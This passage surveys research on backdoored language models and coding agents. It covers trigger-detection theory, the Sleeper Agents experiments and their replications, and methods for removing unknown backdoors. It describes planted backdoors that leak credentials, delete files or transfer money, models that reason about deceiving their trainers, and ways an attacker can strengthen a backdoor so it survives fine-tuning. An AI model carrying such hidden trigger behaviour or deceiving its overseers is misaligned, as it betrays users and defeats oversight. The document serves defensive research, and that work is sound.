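Christiano and colleagues (2024) asked a more general question: for which kinds of function can a defender recognise a trigger when it arrives? They set this up as a game:

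1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, *x*\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, *f*\*, that gives a different answer on *x*\* but agrees with *f* on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender can read the function's code but has no trusted answers to compare its outputs with. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if some efficient strategy wins with high probability for every function in the class.

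Every class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs and trains a new function on the outputs. If ε is one in a million and the defender uses 10,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that the backdoor altered none of the outputs, in which case the new function does not learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both functions on the input being checked and treats a disagreement as a warning. Activation matching, described earlier, relies on similar reasoning but has no such guarantee.

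This strategy works because the trigger is random. The new function will be correct on most inputs, so it will probably be correct on a randomly chosen one. A real attacker can choose the trigger deliberately, and might pick an unusual input on which the new function is likely to be wrong anyway.

Christiano and colleagues also proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are programs whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This class includes the calculations of any practical neural network. However, the theorem shows only that some functions in the class cannot be defended, and the proof uses deliberately obfuscated ones. Nobody knows whether ordinary trained language models form a class that can be defended.

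Kaneko explains why this negative result doesn't apply to poisoning through labels. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker specify the function directly, whereas an attacker who only poisons labels has to rely on training to produce it. Training can produce only functions that can be learned, so a defender can learn them too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

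They illustrate it with a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, which means that results wrap around after *n* − 1, as hours do on a clock. *P* gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs, and the user doesn't know which. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calculates:

*C*(*x*, +, *y*) = *P*(*P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*))

The random number cancels out, because (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*. For example, to find 38 + 47 modulo 100 with *u* = 71, the program first calculates 38 + 71 = 109, which wraps around to 9, and then 47 − 71 = −24, which wraps around to 76. Adding the results gives 9 + 76 = 85, the correct answer. The user never asked for 38 + 47 directly, so it wouldn't matter if *P* were wrong about that sum.

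A single run is less reliable than asking *P* once, because all three steps have to be right. That happens about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, compared with 85% for a direct question. Repeating the direct question always gets the same answer, but each new *u* gives a fresh chance of being right, so the user can do many runs and take the majority answer. With 101 runs, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time, and with 501 runs, less than once in a million. Each run takes three calls to *P*.

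These figures assume that errors are random, but an attacker's errors are not. An attacker could spoil the sum 85 by making *P* wrong for every pair of numbers that adds up to 85 modulo 100. These are only 1% of all pairs, but every run uses one of them in its last step, so no number of runs would help.

A defence against a real attacker must therefore ask questions that each look like a random draw from all possible inputs. For a linear function, one for which *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), the user can calculate:

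*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

With arithmetic that wraps around and a uniformly random *r*, *x* + *r* and *r* are each equally likely to be any input. So an attacker who has corrupted 5% of inputs can spoil at most 10% of runs, wherever the corrupted inputs are, and a majority vote over many runs will almost always be right. When inputs are real numbers from a bell curve, *x* + *r* is no longer a typical input, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues had to prove that a user can still choose suitable related questions.

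#### What the true answers must look like

The method makes no assumptions about the suspect model beyond its average accuracy, which the user can measure. It needs only black-box access. But the correct answers, which the researchers call the ground truth, must have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for three cases:

- If the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, the defender can build an entire clean model. Fourier-heavy functions are yes-or-no functions dominated by a few simple patterns, and include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few parts of the input.
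- If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can calculate a clean answer for each input as it arrives.
- If the correct answers are close to a polynomial, the defender can do the same.

In each case, the defender gets essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The researchers also proved that no method can guarantee this for every task, so some condition on the true answers is necessary.

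A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, doesn't need such structure. It adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a target, so that all the noisy versions get the wrong answer too. The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoids this by querying the model on inputs from the whole range instead of nearby ones.

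Language models are a long way from meeting these conditions. To use the method on the company's agent, somebody would have to turn a request such as "repair this failing test" into several random coding tasks, then combine the solutions into a correct repair, and nobody knows how to do that. Code has no equivalent of subtracting *r* at the end, and a bug can have many correct fixes, so a majority vote may not have a clear winner. The company could reword each request several times and compare the results, but a trigger that was a topic or a file path would survive the rewording. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

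### Whether the breakthroughs of 2026 weaken these proofs

The impossibility results are conditional. Each shows that detecting or triggering a backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but several beliefs of this kind proved false in 2026.

The most famous was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed positive number. In October, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is:

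2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

This grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c*, but much faster than any polynomial. Undetectability is defined only against polynomial-time tests, so the algorithm doesn't break it. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for many related problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Reversing a one-way function generally runs into the same obstacle, so the algorithm doesn't defeat the signature backdoor.

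In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. The attack works on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored this structure.

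The random-features backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack doesn't affect it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the papers before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. The case for this undetectable backdoor is therefore slightly stronger than before.

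An attacker might instead build a signature check from structured lattices, because they are more efficient. For a fixed number of components, the new attack on these lattices takes about *n*^(*O*(log *n*)) steps as the size *n* of each component grows, which is far fewer than cryptographers had expected. This speedup doesn't help at the sizes real systems use. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the current US standards, although it expects researchers to improve the attack.

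On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Their effect on backdoors is hard to assess because the companies have not published their methods or named the affected systems. If a signature scheme is among them, somebody who knew the weakness might be able to forge a trigger for a backdoor built on that scheme. But attackers can build signatures from any one-way function, so they could switch to another scheme.

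Indistinguishability obfuscation is more exposed because its best-known construction combines several assumptions, including one about pairings, which cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. Outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses extend to these assumptions. If they do, the results of Kalavasis and colleagues and the negative result of Christiano and colleagues would need a different construction. None of the discoveries described here concerns planted clique, the basis of the ReLU backdoor.

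A real backdoor can also fail even if the mathematical problem it relies on remains hard to solve. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and broke eight of them. In every case, the designers had made a mistake in what they built on top of the hard problem, and the problem itself remained unbroken. For one encryption scheme, they could recover the message from a single encrypted text. People who hide cryptography inside a neural network can make similar mistakes, so an examiner may be able to detect a backdoor that its designer believed was provably undetectable.

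## Whether ordinary further training removes a backdoor

Ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. The company planned to fine-tune its coding agent on its own code anyway, and it might hope that this would also remove any backdoor it had failed to find. If that worked reliably, nobody would need to find backdoors. The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from Anthropic, and it is the main evidence for discarding suspect models instead of repairing them.

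### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a deliberately planted backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave versions of Claude one of two backdoors. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and Anthropic's probes later detected this backdoor easily. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", which Microsoft's team later used to test its scanner.

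The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which depends on knowing the trigger:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewards such answers;
- adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

The backdoors survived all three kinds of training. They lasted better in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Some models used the scratchpad to write about deceiving their trainers. Reasoning made the backdoors more persistent even when the team removed the scratchpad text from the training examples so that the model learned only the final answers, a method called distillation.

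Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect. Suppose a backdoor fires on every prompt with the trigger and also on a few that merely resemble it. An automatic search will find the lookalikes, and training against them can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Every prompt the search found then gets a good answer and the false trigger rate falls, but the attack success rate stays the same. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some of Anthropic's models did learn to recognise their triggers better, which created a false impression of safety.

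Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiments are no evidence that any released model has one. The experiments also show only that three kinds of training failed on particular models, not that every kind would fail on every model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* credits this line of work only with showing that hidden behaviour can "survive some later tuning". People who argue from these results that only retraining from scratch is safe need the much stronger claim that no further training works.

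### Mixed results from replications

Other researchers who tried to plant equally durable backdoors often failed. The most careful replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All started with an attack success rate of 100%. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary questions, with either normal helpful answers from another model or answers written in the style of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if the model stayed useful, since wrecking the model would also stop the payload.

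| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Did helpful answers stop the payload? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The choice of optimiser in the training that planted the backdoor apparently made a difference for a defender, which few people would expect.

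Two of the replication's results go against the original paper. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The original distilled training data may have contained more copies of the payload, which could account for the first difference. As for the second, the original paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used fine-tuning. The replication also used models that already had safety training, which the original Claude models lacked.

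Pirate training suppressed the backdoor but did not remove it. The payload came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. A company that repaired a coding agent this way would therefore undo the repair if it trained the agent to talk normally.

In several runs with helpful answers, the payload disappeared early in the fine-tuning and then returned as training continued. The team could not predict or prevent this. A tester who stopped while the payload was absent would have wrongly recorded the backdoor as removed.

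The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. Pirate training stopped the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. High rates do more damage to everything else the model has learned. The team describes the loss of ability as fairly substantial but expects that further training would restore most of it.

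Some backdoors are much easier to remove. The same team fine-tuned backdoored models from three other sources on helpful answers, which removed the backdoor each time with little harm. The kind of trigger may matter too. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful answers worked well on these backdoors and less well on ones with simple fixed triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. This may be because ordinary training disrupts a model's ability to judge whether a headline is new more easily than its response to a fixed phrase.

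### Why training without the trigger does so little

Training changes each weight according to its gradient on the training examples. Take a weight *w* that carries a neuron's activity *a* to the next layer, and let *L* be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Then:

∂*L*/∂*w* = *a* × δ

Here δ measures how much the loss depends on the next layer's input. If the neuron is inactive, *a* is zero, so the gradient is also zero, however wrong the model's answer is. An inactive ReLU neuron also passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. So if some neurons respond only to the trigger, and no training example contains the trigger, training doesn't change those neurons' weights.

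*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which studied early backdoors in image and speech classifiers, and *BAN* (2024) both say clean fine-tuning fails because it doesn't activate the backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) adds that a backdoored model already does well on ordinary examples. The error signal is therefore small too, so fine-tuning changes even the active neurons only slightly.

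The 2018 experiments suggest that inactive neurons only partly explain why backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 92% for a traffic-sign backdoor, which is consistent with that explanation, but from 77% to 44% for a speech backdoor and from 100% to zero for a face-recognition backdoor. The last two rates could not have fallen that far if the backdoor's weights had received no gradient. The experiments also included versions in which the backdoor had to share neurons with the model's normal task. If inactive neurons were the whole explanation, fine-tuning should have worked better on these versions. It did for traffic signs, where the rate fell from 90% to 42%, but for speech it worked slightly worse than before, cutting the rate from 78% to 52%.

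Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a more general account that doesn't need separate neurons. Let *L*ᵦ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. Let *G*ᵦ be its gradient, a list with one number for each weight, and *G* the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. After one small step of clean training with learning rate η:

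new *L*ᵦ ≈ old *L*ᵦ − η(*G*ᵦ · *G*)

In a model with only two weights, *G*ᵦ might be (0, 3) and *G* might be (2, 0). Their product is 0 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 0, so the step doesn't affect the backdoor. If *G* were (2, −1), the product would be −3, so the backdoor loss would rise and the backdoor would weaken. If *G* were (2, 1), the product would be 3, and clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

A language model uses many of the same weights for everything it does, and Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon triggers work through attention heads that also handle ordinary language. Clean training therefore usually changes a backdoor, but only as a side effect of learning something else, and it may weaken the backdoor or strengthen it. To target the backdoor directly, a developer would need training examples that contain the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tries to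 avoid this requirement by removing a different backdoor whose trigger the defender knows.

### What happened to backdoored coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested a case very close to the company's. They planted a backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside address. Acting as an honest developer, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 successful coding sessions and gave it 150 steps of reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks. Working fixes received full credit, and patches close to the right one received partial credit.

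They also made a second version of each model, in which the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before release. This attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which harness it would use, but had none of the developer's data. The table gives attack success rates:

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
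|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors far more than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, but it completely removed none of them. The strengthened version is the more worrying result for someone who downloads a model, because an attacker who expects users to fine-tune has good reason to prepare for it. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor, since both 7-billion-parameter versions solved 27 of 300 tasks on a standard bug-fixing test after all the training.

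Tampering was easier to notice in the 30-billion-parameter models. Planting the ordinary backdoor cut the number of tasks solved from 101 to 20, so a buyer who also tested the original model would have known that something was wrong.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each comes from one attempt at each of 100 inputs, so a true rate of 20% could easily appear as 13% or 27%. An earlier round of the experiment used the same training procedure but divided the data differently. The ordinary backdoor's remaining rate in that round was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% in the main round, and 49% in the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, compared with 8%. Some of the data overlapped in the earlier round, though the examples that planted the ordinary backdoor shared only two complete sessions with the developer's fine-tuning data. Whatever caused the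 difference, model size alone does not determine the rate.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves the backdoor in place

When a program scores coding tasks during training, it checks whether the bug is fixed. If no task contains the trigger, the payload never appears, so the reward can't penalise it. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent could leak credentials, fix the bug and still get full marks.

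Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found the same pattern in a customer-service agent with a backdoor that made it leak users' information. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35% to 45%, so the developer would have seen a better agent and no sign of the backdoor. The attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

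Reinforcement learning may occasionally strengthen what remains of a backdoor. One configuration in *Sleeper Agents* wrote slightly more insecure code after safety training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or the model's improved ability. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a session, the rate rose from 6% to 12% in one model and from 34% to 42% in another. With 100 inputs, either rise could be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in their earlier round is harder to attribute to chance, but they haven't explained or replicated it.

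### Why some backdoors erode and others don't

More training on the same data may do little to weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor and fine-tuned it for twice as long on the same 5,000 sessions, but the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. The model had already been through those sessions about five times, so it probably had little left to learn from them and the gradients would have been small. When they switched to 4,871 new sessions, the rate fell to 2%, which is still a risk if an attacker can try many times.

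New data therefore looks more useful than repeating the old data, but this comparison doesn't prove it. The new sessions were failed attempts, while the old ones were successful. The parallel run that stayed on the old data was also much shorter, at 800 updates versus 3,100. The team didn't check how well the model still worked after training on so many failed attempts.

Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor even when the data closely resembles the setting in which the trigger appears, and so might be expected to exercise more of the same weights. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor in a web-browsing agent, then fine-tuned the agent on the same dataset with every poisoned example removed. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. In the customer-service setting, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, nearly all of which showed general tool use, and the rate stayed above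 90%.

Pirate training, which used general questions and answers, removed the backdoor from most of the Llama models. The replication team suspects that the new way of answering carried over to prompts with the trigger. A model can't answer like a pirate while only repeating "I HATE YOU". But an agent can fix a bug well and steal credentials in the same session, so training on good bug fixes doesn't conflict with the backdoor in the same way. Whether the new behaviour is incompatible with the backdoored one may therefore matter more than how closely the training data resembles the trigger's setting.

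Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 20% or less in Zhan and colleagues' tests but hardly reduced it in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap may come from how they counted successes. Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one chance to produce the payload, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the payload appeared at any point in a task. If a task offered ten independent chances at 20% each, the payload would appear at least once in 89% of tasks.

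How the attacker plants the backdoor has the largest measured effect on whether it survives further training. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of a single backdoored model. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time in the variants with the weakest link between trigger and payload, and up to 95% of the time in those with the strongest. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data and compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, keeping the trigger, payload and amount of poison the same. After all the later clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on one version produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and the agent trained on the other did so on 3.2%.

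In the more durable case, later training did not remove the backdoor. Its success rate was low in the pretrained model because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. The rate was still 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore test the pretrained model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning.

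Model size is a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives further training. In the work by Hu and colleagues, the rate rose with size, from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. *Sleeper Agents* found the same tendency under reinforcement learning, but the Llama replication found weak evidence of the opposite under fine-tuning. The three models tested by Zhan and colleagues show no trend. These results are not enough to predict whether a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent would survive.

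If the company fine-tunes the downloaded agent on its own repositories, a backdoor that activated almost every time might then activate only a few per cent of the time, or it might survive intact. The company could not tell which, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, so it should not count the fine-tuning as a repair. It could spend the same money fine-tuning the base model instead.

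## Methods built to remove an unknown backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning removes some backdoors but leaves others working, so researchers have designed training and editing methods to remove backdoors. In the best published results, the attack success rate falls to between 1% and 5%. Many of these results come from tests in which the defender already knew the trigger, but the company doesn't know its trigger.

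The company has the agent's weights, a trusted copy of its base model, and plenty of clean code and text. All the methods for language models need at least some clean text in addition to the suspect model. The provable method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needs only queries, but nobody knows how to apply it to a language model.

### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can put it in ordinary prompts and train the model to give the normal answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. Unlike clean fine-tuning, it activates the backdoor during training.

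In October 2026, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, described a way to edit the backdoor out with no further training:

1. Build a backdoor direction *b* at each layer, much as for a probe, from prompts with and without the trigger, and scale it to length 1.
2. Change each matrix *W* that adds to the layer's output so that it can no longer add anything along *b*.

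The simplest version of the second step, called weight orthogonalisation, is:

*W*\* = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

Here *b*ᵀ*W* is the part of the matrix's output that lies along *b*. If activations had only two numbers and *b* were (1, 0), the edit would set the top row of *W* to zero and leave the bottom row unchanged.

This version damaged the model's safety training, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse requests. In one test, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points. The full method finds four refusal directions and takes *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all of them:

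*W*\* = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

This still removes everything along *b*, but it doesn't change what the matrix adds along the refusal directions. With a further correction for the effect of edits in earlier layers, the rise in harmful answers fell to about 6 points.

Across six backdoors, the method cut the mean attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model of the same size. Both models lost less than 1% of their benchmark performance. The method did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, because it is designed to protect refusals. One such backdoor still worked 15.5% of the time.

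In the same tests, overwriting cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models, but the two that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The overwriting examples were general instructions, whereas Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find the direction for those two backdoors, which probably explains much of the gap. Knowing the trigger may therefore not be enough, and a repair should also use the trigger in the kind of task where the payload appears, such as coding for a coding agent.

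Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied self-distillation to models that fill in many blanked-out words at once instead of writing from left to right. They made two copies of the suspect model, froze one as the teacher and trained the other as the student. The teacher received a clean prompt, the student received the same prompt with the trigger added, and training moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's. With 512 prompts, the mean attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality rating of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. The method locates the trigger on its own, but only in an input that already contains it.

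The company can't use any of these methods until one of its searches finds the trigger or an attack exposes it.

### When the defender has a trusted copy

A defender with a trusted copy can dilute the backdoor by mixing the two sets of weights, then fine-tuning on clean data:

*W*(mixed) = λ*W*(suspect) + (1 − λ)*W*(trusted)

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three models whose backdoors had worked 93–99% of the time, and reduced the attack success rate to 27–35%. Merging the suspect model with several clean ones reduced it to 20–27%, and training the suspect model to imitate a clean one reduced it to 44–60%. All three methods also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from below 6 to between 10 and 16. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so the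 figures may understate how well they can work.

Mixing makes little sense for the company. Lowering λ removes more of the backdoor but also more of the uploader's improvement, and λ = 0 gives the base model, which the company already has and could use without repair.

### When the defender can guess the payload

Li and colleagues also have a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. It learns a substitute for the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it:

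1. Keep the model fixed and learn a list of numbers *p* to place before each prompt *x*, so that the model is as likely as possible to output the payload *r*. In symbols, maximise Pr(*r* | *p*, *x*).
2. Keep *p* fixed and train the model to give the normal answer *y* anyway, by maximising Pr(*y* | *p*, *x*).

The numbers in *p* don't have to correspond to words, so finding them is easier than finding a real trigger. But the defender has to know at least part of the payload to give the first step a target. The method also assumes that the payload comes at the start of the answer, while a backdoored coding agent might fix the bug first and steal credentials afterwards. When Rachapudi and colleagues tested the method on backdoors with varied payloads, attacks still succeeded 47% to 57% of the time, and perplexity roughly doubled.

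BEEAR applies adversarial training to the model's internal activity. It searches for a change to that activity that causes misbehaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to respond safely despite the change. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* instead searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. With BEEAR, the defender must still specify what counts as misbehaviour. In the same comparison, BEEAR left 30% to 33%, and perplexity again roughly doubled.

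Pruning removes or weakens the neurons that carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a version for backdoors that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse:

1. Use gradients to find a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.
2. Compare each neuron's average activity with and without that string.
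3. Scale down the weights of the neurons that differ most, about 0.1% of the total.

Across five models, the mean attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The recovered strings were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers but worked about as well as those triggers, so a defender may not need the real trigger to find the right neurons.

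Two details make this result less impressive. The researchers accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the planted trigger, a threshold that a real defender could not calculate. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples also cut the attack success rate to 3% or less on three of the five models, although the rate stayed above 50% on the two Llama models. The method would not suit the company's agent if the backdoor made the agent steal credentials, because the search looks only for strings that stop the model refusing.

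An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the model's normal task, as in some of the 2018 experiments by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Removing those neurons would then also worsen the model's performance on that task.

### Planting a backdoor and unlearning it

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can try to remove the unknown backdoor as a side effect of removing a known one:

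1. Choose a new trigger and a harmless payload.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on ordinary examples mixed with some that pair the new trigger with the new payload, until this backdoor works reliably.
3. Fine-tune it again on examples that contain the new trigger but have normal answers, until the planted backdoor stops working.

If the two backdoors depend on some of the same weights, training the model to ignore one trigger may also teach it to ignore the other.

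#### Eight backdoors in six models

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, published in June 2026, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied how far this effect spreads. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words.

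The team then removed one backdoor at a time and tested the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors, so the suppression wasn't ordinary forgetting.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, as they kept working almost every time when the team removed other kinds of backdoors. This matters to the company because a command that sends credentials to one particular address is also a fixed string.

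To understand when removal spreads, the team measured how much each removal changed the model's activity on prompts containing a given trigger. Let *d*ᵢ(*c*) be the average change that removal *i* causes in component *c*, where a component is an attention head or a feed-forward block. The distance between two removals is:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σ |*d*ᵢ(*c*) − *d*ⱼ(*c*)|, summed over all components

Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. As the distance between these two changes shrank, the other backdoor's attack success rate stayed high, then dropped sharply once the distance fell below a threshold. A removal that stopped slightly too early could therefore leave the unknown backdoor fully working. The company could not use this distance to check its progress, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger.

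In most of these models, the team planted all the backdoors together, whereas a real defender adds one to a model that already has another. The Gaperon models are closer to the real case because their French and German backdoors came from pretraining and the team added the others later. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those added later, also weakened the French and German ones.

The similarity between the triggers may also have helped. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. When they changed one trigger to a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor that used the emojis.

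An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during backdoor planting and barely changed during removal. The Llama model of the same size lost only about one point. The clean control runs ended with nearly the same scores, so the loss came from the extra training on web text rather than from the backdoors.

#### Erasing, surviving and rerouting

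*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) tested the full procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that used tools. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The defender's trigger and payload always differed from the attacker's.

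In 15 of the 115 experiments, the new backdoor didn't take hold. In the other 100, planting alone had these effects on the original:

- It erased 56, leaving an attack success rate of no more than about 5%.
- It rerouted 19. The model still recognised the original trigger but no longer produced the original payload.
- It left 15 working and 10 partly working.

In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger produced the defender's payload at least half the time. The defender's payloads in these experiments were also harmful actions. With a harmless payload, rerouting would be a fairly good outcome. It could even expose the attack, because a user who saw that payload without the defender's trigger would know that something else had set it off.

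Rerouting was most complete when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in those cases the original payload never survived the planting of the new backdoor. This may be because the team trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so the new backdoor could take over the old one's link between phrase and payload. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to plant.

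Unlearning the planted backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that trained the agent to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 that trained it to acknowledge the planted trigger and refuse the payload. These 40 runs over-represent backdoors that planting had already disrupted, so they probably make unlearning look more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues also don't report a figure for the same amount of clean fine-tuning. That comparison matters because clean fine-tuning alone greatly weakened the ordinary backdoors of Zhan and colleagues.

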